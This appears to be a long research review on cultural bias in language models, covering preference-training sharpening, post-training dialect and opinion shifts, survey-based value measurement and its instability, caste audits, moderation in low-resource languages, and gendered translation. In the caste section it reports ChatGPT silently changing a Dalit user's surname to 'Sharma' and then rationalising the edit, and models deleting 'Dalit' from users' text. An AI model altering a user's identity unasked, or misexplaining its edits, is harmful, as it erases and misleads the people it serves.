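Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave y before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from that starting point. Apart from π_ref, this is the temperature formula with β in place of T. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to at least the tenth power. If the starting model is neutral and β is 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters becomes 98/2, and an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999/0.0001. Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not undo this, because the larger skew is now in the weights.

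Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and sharpening is often useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error, which a majority vote is good at removing. But the formula does not distinguish a rater who misread the question from a rater from another culture.

The term π_ref also carries the skew from pretraining into the result. If raters are evenly split, the trained model keeps whatever imbalance it started with. In the extreme case, an answer with zero probability at the start still has zero probability at the end, however many raters would have liked it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse".

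Raters may add their own bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar-sounding text. If most annotators come from one culture, that culture's conventions will presumably sound more familiar to them. A model can also pick up a habit from a small amount of data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

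Post-training does not always narrow a model's answers too far. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, vary their answers more than the human data they are supposed to match. Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training narrows the answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which training on example answers preserved variety and only preference training reduced it, but Jang and colleagues saw variety decline at both stages. Both findings could be right, because the two studies measured different things.

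### Dialects, languages and opinions

Post-training can affect which group a model serves best. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) followed nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or Mistral, through the stages of post-training. In one test, each model read a transcript of a word-guessing game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English and had to name the secret word. The pretrained models were correct only about 5% to 8% of the time in all three dialects. Training on example answers then raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points.

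Everyone gained from this training, so it did not harm Indian speakers in absolute terms. It did create a quality-of-service gap where there had hardly been one, though the earlier models failed more than nine times in ten, which left little room for a difference between groups.

The models' answers to opinion questions also moved towards those of Americans. Ryan and colleagues took 245 questions from international surveys and measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of people in seven countries. The figures below are for Llama 2, in percentage points. A positive number means the model was closer to American opinion than to the other country's.

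| Compared with | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The shifts are small, but the other models showed similar trends. There was no significant change relative to Germany and Australia. Three of the four finished chat models were trained on preferences generated by GPT-4 rather than by people, so American raters don't readily explain the shifts.

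The effect on other languages was mostly good. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly, even though the developers had mainly English assistants in mind. One reason is that about 13% of the example answers used to train a model called Tülu 2 happened to be in other languages, mainly because they included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Only 71 of the examples were in Bengali, and all four chat models got worse in Bengali on a second task, finding answers in a passage.

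Bias in the training signal doesn't always reach the model. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model, a separate program that scores answers during training, used to train Starling, a chat model based on Mistral. When they gave the reward model questions such as which country has the best flag, its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But Starling's ranking hardly resembled the reward model's and stayed close to the original Mistral's, probably because few training prompts involved opinions about countries, which gave the reward model's bias little chance to take effect.

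This study compared models that other people had built, so it could not isolate what caused each change. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a controlled experiment. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. Early in training on example answers, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, subjects the researchers had left out of the training.

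With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the view they had been asked to adopt. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training combines many aims. The results show that a preference can spread well beyond the questions used to teach it, but they do not establish how far this has happened in any product.

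Other recent comparisons suggest that the direction of post-training's effect depends on the developer's choices. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which examined how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences, found that post-training shifted Llama towards the preferences but DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models prefer the identity culturally related to a given item, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Pretrained models scored 0.51 to 0.55 and post-trained ones 0.60 to 0.74, so post-training strengthened a slight existing preference. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that post-training can narrow a model even when it is meant to fit the model to particular cultures.

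### Common words that models misread

A shortage of data is not the whole problem. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that in Arabic, models often do not do best with the names they have read most often. They collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They placed these in matching sentences and asked models to pick out the name.

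In Arabic, Llama 3.3 identified 95.6% of the Western places but only 80.7% of the Arab ones. In English, the gap nearly disappeared (99.9% and 98.6%). But even in Arabic, the model did slightly better with Arab authors and drinks than with Western ones.

Naous and Xu compared these results with how often each name occurs in mC4, the multilingual version of C4. Models did poorly with some very rare names and best with names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy also fell for names with more than a million occurrences, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

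Many of these very common names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped", so most of its occurrences may have nothing to do with food. "Lasagna", written in Arabic letters, has only one meaning. On the most common Arab place names, most models scored close to 90% when the name had no second meaning, but even the largest models barely reached 70% when it did. Farsi, Urdu and several other languages share the Arabic script, which adds to the confusion. The name of one Moroccan town, for instance, is also the Farsi word for "weight".

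The way a program cuts text into tokens seems to make this worse. Tokenisers usually give a common string of letters its own token and split rarer strings into pieces. A common word that can mean either a dish or "upside down" therefore reaches the model as the same token in both senses, and only the surrounding words can distinguish them. Accuracy was lowest for names that formed a single token. On those names, models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, did worse than models with medium-sized ones.

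This evidence is correlational. Naous and Xu compared existing models that differ in many ways, and mC4 is only a stand-in for training data that developers keep private. Still, the results suggest that adding Arabic text would help with rare names but might not help with the most common ones, because it would also add uses of those words in their other senses.

### More Chinese in pretraining

The mix of languages in pretraining can also affect how a model interprets pictures. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built two sets of models that answer questions about images. Both sets used the same image-reading component, but one used Llama 2 as its language model and the other used Baichuan2. Both language models had 7 billion weights and were trained on 2 trillion tokens, but Llama 2's tokens were mostly English, while Baichuan2's were a balanced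 mix of English and Chinese. The researchers measured bias by dividing a model's score on Western material by its score on East Asian material, so 1 means equal performance.

One task was to name the emotion that English-speaking or Chinese-speaking annotators said a work of art evokes. Another was to answer factual questions about photographs from English-speaking countries or China.

| Task | Language of the prompt | Llama 2 | Baichuan2 |
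|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in art | English | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Emotions in art | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Questions about photographs | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |

With English prompts, bias was modestly lower with Baichuan2, but the difference was significant only for the art task, where the right answer depends on the viewer. With Chinese prompts, the reduction was much larger and extended to factual questions. The lower bias ratio on the art task in English probably doesn't reflect worse performance on Western material, because the Baichuan2 models did better on that task, and a model that did better on one half of a task generally did better on the other half too.

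Prompting in Chinese also helped Baichuan2 more than Llama 2. When Ananthram and colleagues mapped the models' intermediate activations to the nearest words, they got only English words from Llama 2, even while it was writing fluent Chinese, and words in both languages from Baichuan2.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of language, the most obvious difference between the models. The researchers used the chat versions of both, and two different companies had post-trained them and had chosen and filtered the pretraining data in their own ways.

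Ananthram and colleagues also tried adding Chinese later, in the stage that joins the language model to the image component, by replacing half the English text with Chinese for the same images. This made no consistent difference on the factual tasks. On the art task with English prompts, it raised Baichuan2's bias from 1.98 to 3.40, apparently because the model now tied each language more closely to its speakers' point of view. The researchers conclude that developers need to address the bias early because the final stages cannot fix it. But the experiment supports that conclusion for only one kind of late training, and its Chinese text was machine-translated from English.

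## How is cultural bias measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Researchers usually find out whose values a model expresses by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The World Values Survey has asked adults in more than 100 countries about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

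### Giving a model a survey

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known study to compare a language model's survey answers with those of people around the world. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each of the World Values Survey questions they used, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

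Atari and colleagues describe GPT as WEIRD, a psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Their results don't show which of the five matters most. GPT's resemblance to a country's people rose with the country's income per head, with a correlation of 0.85, so "rich" fits the data at least as well as "Western". Western countries were GPT's nearest neighbours, but it was still an outlier from all the human populations on two of the main patterns in the data.

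Later studies broadly agree. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) examined five versions of GPT released between 2020 and 2024, and found that they clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 leading models in 2026. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, most models were secular and put personal freedom ahead of economic security, as Western publics do, but generally more strongly than those publics. The exceptions included Grok, which gave much more traditional answers on religion, and Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, which rated God as extremely important.

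### Turning answers into a distance

To say how far a model is from a country, researchers need a formula, and they have not agreed on one. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that use about eight different methods of comparison. One of these is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. For a question with k ordered options, the normalised version is

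W = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₍ₖ₋₁₎ − G₍ₖ₋₁₎|) / (k − 1),

where Fᵢ is the share of people who chose option i or a lower one, and Gᵢ is the same share for the model. It is 0 if the two sets of answers are identical, and 1 if all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is always at the other.

Suppose that people and a model answer a question with four options as follows:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
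|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| People, running total | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.0, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.33. Comparing averages would give the same result here, since people average 3 and the model 2, a difference of a third of the scale. If instead half the people chose option 1 and half chose option 4, while the model split its answers equally between options 2 and 3, both averages would be 2.5 and comparing them would show no difference. The Wasserstein distance would still be 0.33, because it takes into account how the answers are spread, and the country's answers are at the two extremes while the model's are in the middle.

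The distance can still make a model look accurate when it only gives middling answers, because an answer in the exact middle of the scale is never more than 0.5 from anyone's. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models described the values of different countries, their descriptions clustered near the middle on nearly every dimension. A country whose people hold middling views would therefore look well represented, even if the model had no information about it.

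Most methods also treat each question separately, although people's opinions on different questions tend to be linked. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society, for example, is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured these links for four fairly small models. When Mistral gave its reasons before each randomly sampled answer, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's were. But the links between its answers differed from the American pattern by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while the human populations differed from one another by only 0.64 to 0.95. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly concludes that matching people's answers one question at a time doesn't make a model representative of them.

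### Testing knowledge, and letting the model talk

A second type of test covers facts and customs, such as what people in a region eat for breakfast. Most of these questions have right answers, which makes them easier to score. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tests, including BLEnD, which has 52,600 questions and answers about daily life in 16 countries and regions. It also cites a test in which models' error rates on facts about sub-Saharan Africa were about 1.5 times those for North America.

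Automatic scoring can mark right answers wrong. In *WikiOriginQA* (2026), it marked GPT-5 wrong on 79 of 108 questions drawn from Japanese sources, but a manual check found that many of these "errors" came from differences in how the model and the answer key translated Japanese or spelled it in Roman letters. A knowledge test can also miss what a model assumes when no country is named. GPT-4o knew that Japanese pumpkins are green, so it would have passed any question about their colour that mentioned Japan.

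Tests translated from English measure the biases their original designers thought to look for. *JUBAKU* (2026) tested nine Japanese models with dialogues that native speakers wrote around Japanese stereotypes, such as those about regional dialects. The models chose the unbiased reply 23% of the time, compared with 91% for human annotators and 50% for guessing. They did better on three tests adapted from English. The writers designed the dialogues to make the models fail, so the 23% doesn't measure how often such stereotypes appear in ordinary use. But the results show that a good score on a translated test doesn't rule out bias involving local stereotypes.

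The third approach is to ask open questions and analyse what the model writes. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and can reveal assumptions that a list of options would hide. Mushtaq and colleagues wrote 175 such questions and used a program to sort the answers by cultural perspective. Their score is 0% if every answer takes the same perspective and 100% if the answers divide evenly among perspectives. GPT-4o scored 13%. But the result depends on the sorting program and its list of perspectives, and a model could raise its score by mentioning many cultures superficially or wrongly.

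A model's answers to questions about values may not predict its behaviour. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work in which models' stated values correlated only weakly with their behaviour in situations where those values mattered. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined models' advice to users from different countries. The advice to Japanese users was more traditional and group-minded than the Japanese public's own survey answers, which suggests that it reflected an outdated stereotype of Japan. A questionnaire about the models' own values would not have revealed this.

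### How stable are the scores?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against trusting survey scores in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and varied only the presentation. Some versions listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important", and others reversed the order. Some asked for the number of an option and others for its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who listed the options in a different order could therefore reach a different conclusion about the model's culture.

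Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they hid the cultural question inside a task. For example, they had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to sound more individualist or more collectivist, then asked the models which version they preferred. On some cultural dimensions, the preference changed when a model had to explain its choice first, or when the prompt called it a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

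Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Their study made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a five-point scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

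The ranking is still meaningful, because a model that has to pick one of two equally good job applicants can't answer "no preference", so it matters how it breaks ties. But breaking a tie in favour of one country is much weaker evidence of bias than valuing its people's lives more. A later paper from Mazeika's group, *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), still reports how models value different countries.

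Khan and colleagues acknowledge that human respondents are also sensitive to wording and to the number of options, which survey researchers have long had to allow for. They also found that the way countries group together on a few cultural dimensions is a poor guide to how they group on all six, in both human and model data, which is a reason to distrust short surveys in general. Khan and colleagues say they have not shown such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, to prevent them from choosing whichever format gives the most striking result.

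The fullest follow-up supports both sides to some extent. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models in thirty different wordings. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is how much the answer varies between identical runs, σ_prompt is how much it varies with the wording, and σ_culture is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of world values, about as far as the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

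Yet every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in the half that favours self-expression, as in earlier studies. The noise doesn't contradict this, because the "signal" in their noise-to-signal ratio, σ_culture, is the difference between models. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer to a question, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio could be very high, even though every model was far from Pakistani opinion. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models against one another, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they lean the same way.

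The models were scattered widely along the map's second axis, which runs from traditional to secular, so the results supported only part of the "Western" label. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, and most of the models they tested were small. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, while AceGPT, built for Arabic speakers, refused questions about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so a model that refuses sensitive questions may be hardest to measure where cultural differences are greatest.

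Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, taking dozens of samples and reporting several measures. Always taking Mistral's most likely words, instead of sampling, raised the mean squared gap between its answers and Americans' from 0.022 to 0.188. By comparison, the gap between Germany and Iran is 0.069. Most of the 25 studies in Libovický's list used only one of these methods, so a single published score deserves little weight. A bias that recurs across different models, wordings and research groups is stronger evidence.

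### Is the bias simply Western?

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the idea that the culture of the training data or the developers determines a model's answers. Western models put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured values such as harmony.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people, using a questionnaire about morality and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but this difference was only a tenth as large as the lean itself. These results are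 compatible with Kan and colleagues' study, because a Chinese model can value harmony more than an American model and still be closer to the American public than to the Chinese one. Haslett and colleagues' evidence should carry more weight, since Kan and colleagues' study is only a four-page workshop paper.

Haslett and colleagues also used the average Chinese answers as a baseline, a check that other studies would do well to copy. On the morality questionnaire, these averages were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Opinion within China varies so much that this test would make even the Chinese public look a little American. All twenty models leaned towards Americans substantially more than this baseline did.

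A model's answers can depend more on the language of the question than on who built the model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and two forms of written Chinese, and the answers grouped by language more than by model. Research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, described in the *Economist* article, suggests one reason is that the dominant culture in a dataset can be a government's official one. In the languages of countries with little press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government than they did in English, apparently because state-controlled media had shaped the available text.

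Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found that language models can default to a non-Western country. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, and asked eight models each one in 24 languages, telling them to choose a place themselves and answer briefly. The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official, from 43% of the time for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. When they chose another country, five of the eight chose Japan most often, two chose the United States most often, and Gemini chose Japan and the United States equally often.

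Much of Japan's lead in the overall ranking comes from the answers in English, where the United States couldn't count as a foreign country. Of those 10,560 answers, 31% referred to a country where English is official, and 2,893 mentioned Japan. In the 22 languages where both countries count as foreign, Japan had about 10,400 mentions to the United States' 8,800, and each led in 11 languages. "Obsessed" is therefore an exaggeration, but Japan is still more prominent than we would expect if models always defaulted to the West.

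In the OLMo models, the concentration on Japan and the United States first became clear when developers trained the models on example answers. The researchers tested this only in English. Models that prefer Japanese examples can still serve Japanese people poorly and present their culture mostly through stereotypes, as the old-fashioned advice to Japanese users shows.

### What should a model match?

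Even a perfectly stable score would need a target to be judged against. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes that regulators compare models with survey samples from different countries. The best argument for using a country's own sample as the target is that Egyptians, for example, have a better claim than a company in California to set the norms of a chatbot that advises millions of them. A national survey is a public record of their views that anyone can check.

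But a national average reflects the nation's hierarchies. Suppose that 70% of a country's people believe a wife should obey her husband. A model that matched the majority would give that answer to every woman who asked for advice, and one that matched the full distribution would give it to seven in ten. In India, a model that accurately reproduced national opinion on marriage between castes would give Dalits the views of the much larger population that has traditionally excluded them.

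Other tests use equality between cultures as their standard. *DiSCo* (2026), which has models choose among options from different cultures, defines zero bias as choosing each culture equally often. The argument for this standard is that a people's way of life doesn't matter less because the people is small or has published little text. If models mentioned peoples in proportion to their population, a people of 50,000 would appear in about one of every 160,000 answers, which is hardly better than being left out, whereas an equal share would keep it visible.

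However, equal shares depend on who draws up the list. If Denmark, Norway and Sweden are three entries and India is one, Scandinavia gets three times India's share, although India has more than sixty times as many people. Minorities within India would get nothing unless somebody listed them separately. The census comparison that Seth and colleagues used for stories about Indian families avoids this problem, but it leaves small groups with very small shares.

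Answers that match a national average or an equal share can still harm someone. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, therefore checked models' survey answers against human rights principles as well as the values of WEIRD countries. Such a minimum standard protects people whom a majority would outvote. But someone still has to choose and interpret the principles, and a government that dislikes the result may well object that they are Western.

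The sensible target depends on what the system is for. A model that summarises public opinion should reproduce the country's real disagreements. A model that advises one person should start from that person's circumstances, which a national average may describe badly. A set of children's stories might reasonably give small cultures more space than would be proportional to their population. If a city uses a model to decide requests for help with rent, it needs to know how often the model wrongly refuses people in each group, and how closely the model matches survey answers is irrelevant.

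## Who is harmed, and how?

In March 2025, the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in his application for a fellowship in Bengaluru. ChatGPT also gave him the surname Sharma, which Indians associate with privileged castes. Singha is a Dalit, and his real surname signals it. The application didn't mention a surname, so ChatGPT apparently guessed one from the "s" in his email address.

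No survey score could show that this happened or what it meant to Singha. Evidence of harm has to come from outputs that would plausibly hurt someone or from the people affected, and researchers have collected far more outputs than personal accounts.

### Caste

Singha's story opens *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, Nilesh Christopher's October 2025 investigation for *MIT Technology Review*. Christopher and Jay Chooi, a Harvard student who researches AI safety, developed a test inspired by earlier academic studies of fairness. They found caste bias in two OpenAI products, GPT-5, which had become the model behind ChatGPT that August, and Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions.

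In July 2026, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH) reported that GPT-5 often completed the sentence "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". When asked who is clever, GPT-5 overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin", traditionally the highest-ranking caste.

The same account describes an audit that gave identical prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a research lab, all three gave names like Amit Sharma, and none gave a Dalit surname. For a sewage cleaner, Gemini and Grok both gave the generic name Rajesh Kumar. For "manual scavenging", the illegal but persistent practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok gave Ramesh Valmiki, a surname from communities historically forced into this work, while Gemini and Claude gave less specific names. None of the three pointed out that the practice is discriminatory.

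The audit also included requests to make emails and biographies more professional. Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from an email in which a man introduced himself as a Dalit researcher. Claude kept the word for one doctor but removed it from another person's biography. Grok was the most likely to keep it, although it had also produced the most blatant stereotype. A single score for caste bias would not distinguish stereotyping Dalits from removing mention of their identity.

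In another test, Gemini wrote about successful entrepreneurs. It gave Sunita Kamble, whose surname is Dalit, a sustainable packaging company that helps marginalised women. It gave Meena Sharma a health-technology company funded by venture capital. The difference suggests caste bias, but the first names also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of caste.

CSOH doesn't report how many times the audit ran each prompt, so its examples can't show how often such answers occur. Completing a sentence also forces a model to name somebody, so the objection Khan and colleagues raised about forced choices could also apply here. The results still fit with Christopher's investigation and with the stories in which Seth and colleagues found too many upper-caste families. *DECASTE*, which presents a method for detecting explicit and implicit caste bias, still describes the problem as underexplored.

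These tests all examined outputs, and Singha's case is the clearest evidence of an effect on a person. He told Christopher that the change brought back the pain of growing up anxious about his surname, and said of ChatGPT, "It reaffirms who is normal or fit to write an academic cover letter." *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (Ghosh, 2026) describes what is evidently the same incident. When the applicant asked for an explanation, ChatGPT suggested that "Sharma" might bring more success because it is common among people who get hired. A model can produce a plausible reason after the fact, so this reply isn't good evidence of why the edit happened, but it still told a Dalit applicant that an upper-caste name might improve his chances.

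Eight days after the investigation appeared, OpenAI described GPT-5 as its least biased model. The bias OpenAI had found mostly involved personal opinions, one-sided coverage and emotionally charged language, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A test for those faults could easily miss a changed surname. After *Wired* separately tested Sora, OpenAI told reporters that it was looking for ways to adjust its training data and users' prompts to reduce bias, but gave no details, Futurism reports.

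### Posts wrongly removed, and abuse left up

Social media companies use automated filters and human moderators to find posts that break their rules. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) investigated how well this works in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Developers have little good training data for these "low-resource" languages, although three of them have around 80 million speakers or more. The researchers work for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and people who post in these languages.

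| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 42% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 22% | 76% |

The survey relies on people's own accounts, and some of the removed posts may well have broken the rules. Local digital rights groups distributed it, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The samples are also modest. The Tamil figures, for example, come from 147 people in India and Sri Lanka (CDT, 2025). The survey had no comparison group of English speakers, so it can't show that moderation is worse in these languages than in English.

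A filter that handles a language poorly will miss more harmful posts and wrongly remove more harmless ones, so the same people may have reason to complain that platforms remove both too little and too much. Suppose that in each of two languages, 50 of every 1,000 posts are harmful. In the first language, the filter misses 10% of the harmful posts and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones. In the second, it misses 40% and wrongly removes 10%. Speakers of the first language would see 5 harmful posts stay up and lose 19 harmless ones, while speakers of the second would see 20 stay up and lose 95. Making the filter stricter in the second language would catch more harmful posts but remove even more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the company needs a filter that handles the language better.

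The interviews support this explanation. One company machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them, which surprised the language specialists Elswah and colleagues consulted. Former Quechua moderators said that harmful posts had stayed up because the abusive terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators could not point to a rule the posts had broken. Some people noticed this and used Quechua to post things they expected the platform to remove in Spanish.

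Training data for Tamil comes largely from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature, but people online often write spoken Tamil in Roman letters and mix it with English. Moroccans, Algerians and Tunisians also mix languages and write Arabic in Roman letters, and there is little data on either habit. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages, and they likewise report that automated moderation handles these languages poorly.

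Other failures begin with the platforms' rules. Tamil users said platforms didn't act on caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. People from oppressed castes reported well-known slurs and got no reply. Another person repeatedly reported harassing messages, which stayed up, but when that person posted screenshots of them, the platform removed the screenshots.

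We can't tell from these studies how many of the mistakes came from AI. Human moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or about one every 30 to 40 seconds over eight hours. Many also had to judge posts in dialects they didn't speak well, as when a Tunisian reviewed posts from the Gulf. Their decisions can then become training data for automated filters, which may repeat their mistakes.

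Adapting moderation rules to each country doesn't always help. TikTok moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. Such rules follow local custom, or at least the company's version of it, but they restrict women who want to challenge that custom. Applying one set of rules everywhere protects dissent better but makes local insults easier to miss.

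Hundreds of users described their own experience, so this evidence reflects people's lives more directly than the caste audits do. It's good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of its size. Elswah and colleagues also cite cases in which moderation failures contributed to mass violence, including in Myanmar, where the Rohingya have since brought claims against Facebook.

### Speech and translation

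Speech recognition turns speech into text, and researchers usually judge it by the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words the person actually said. If someone says "I did not receive the payment" and the system writes "I did now receive the payment", the error rate is one in six, or 17%. A system that writes "payments" for "payment" gets the same score, though only the first mistake would mislead a benefits office.

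The word error rate is also calculated as if there were one right way to write down what somebody said. Quechua is mainly a spoken language, and people spell the same word differently even within a dialect. A system could therefore recognise a Quechua word correctly and still have it counted as an error because of its spelling. In English, the expected spelling is usually clear.

Two people CDT interviewed had problems with automatic captions. One asked a US-based company to improve its Tamil captions, and the company replied that this was not a priority. The other makes music videos in Quechua, partly to share the language with people who don't speak it, and could not get captions for them. These complaints show how people can lose a service, but not how often speech recognition fails. A missing caption wouldn't appear in any error rate, because there is no transcript to score. Covert prejudice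 against people who speak a dialect is a separate problem from failing to transcribe it, because a model can show that prejudice even when it interprets every word correctly.

Some translation errors are easier to test for. Bengali pronouns don't indicate gender, so someone translating a Bengali sentence about an engineer into English has to find out the engineer's gender, guess it or avoid it. Ghosh had ChatGPT translate sentences about 50 occupations into English from Bengali and five other languages without gendered pronouns. ChatGPT used "he" for engineers, mechanics and pilots, and "she" for nurses, therapists and assistants. For some occupations, such as lawyer, it used "he/she", so it was able to leave the gender unspecified.

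The bias also appeared in translations into Bengali. Bengali pronouns express respect, and ChatGPT used a more respectful one for a male teacher than for a female teacher. English pronouns make no such distinction, so an English speaker checking the translation would be unlikely to notice this. These experiments examined only outputs. ChatGPT has changed a good deal since Ghosh began them in 2023, but the gendered translations persisted in a later check with GPT-4o.

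### Personal advice

In early 2026, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested three leading models on ten dilemmas: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one dilemma, a newly married woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career. In another, the eldest child of ageing parents gets a valuable job offer abroad. Some prompts were in English and others in the main language of the user's country, and some added a sentence such as "I am from India".

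Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit compared each score with a value for the user's country based on the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

The averages below are worked out from the audit's published scores, with gaps calculated before rounding.

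| Country | Survey value | Models' advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
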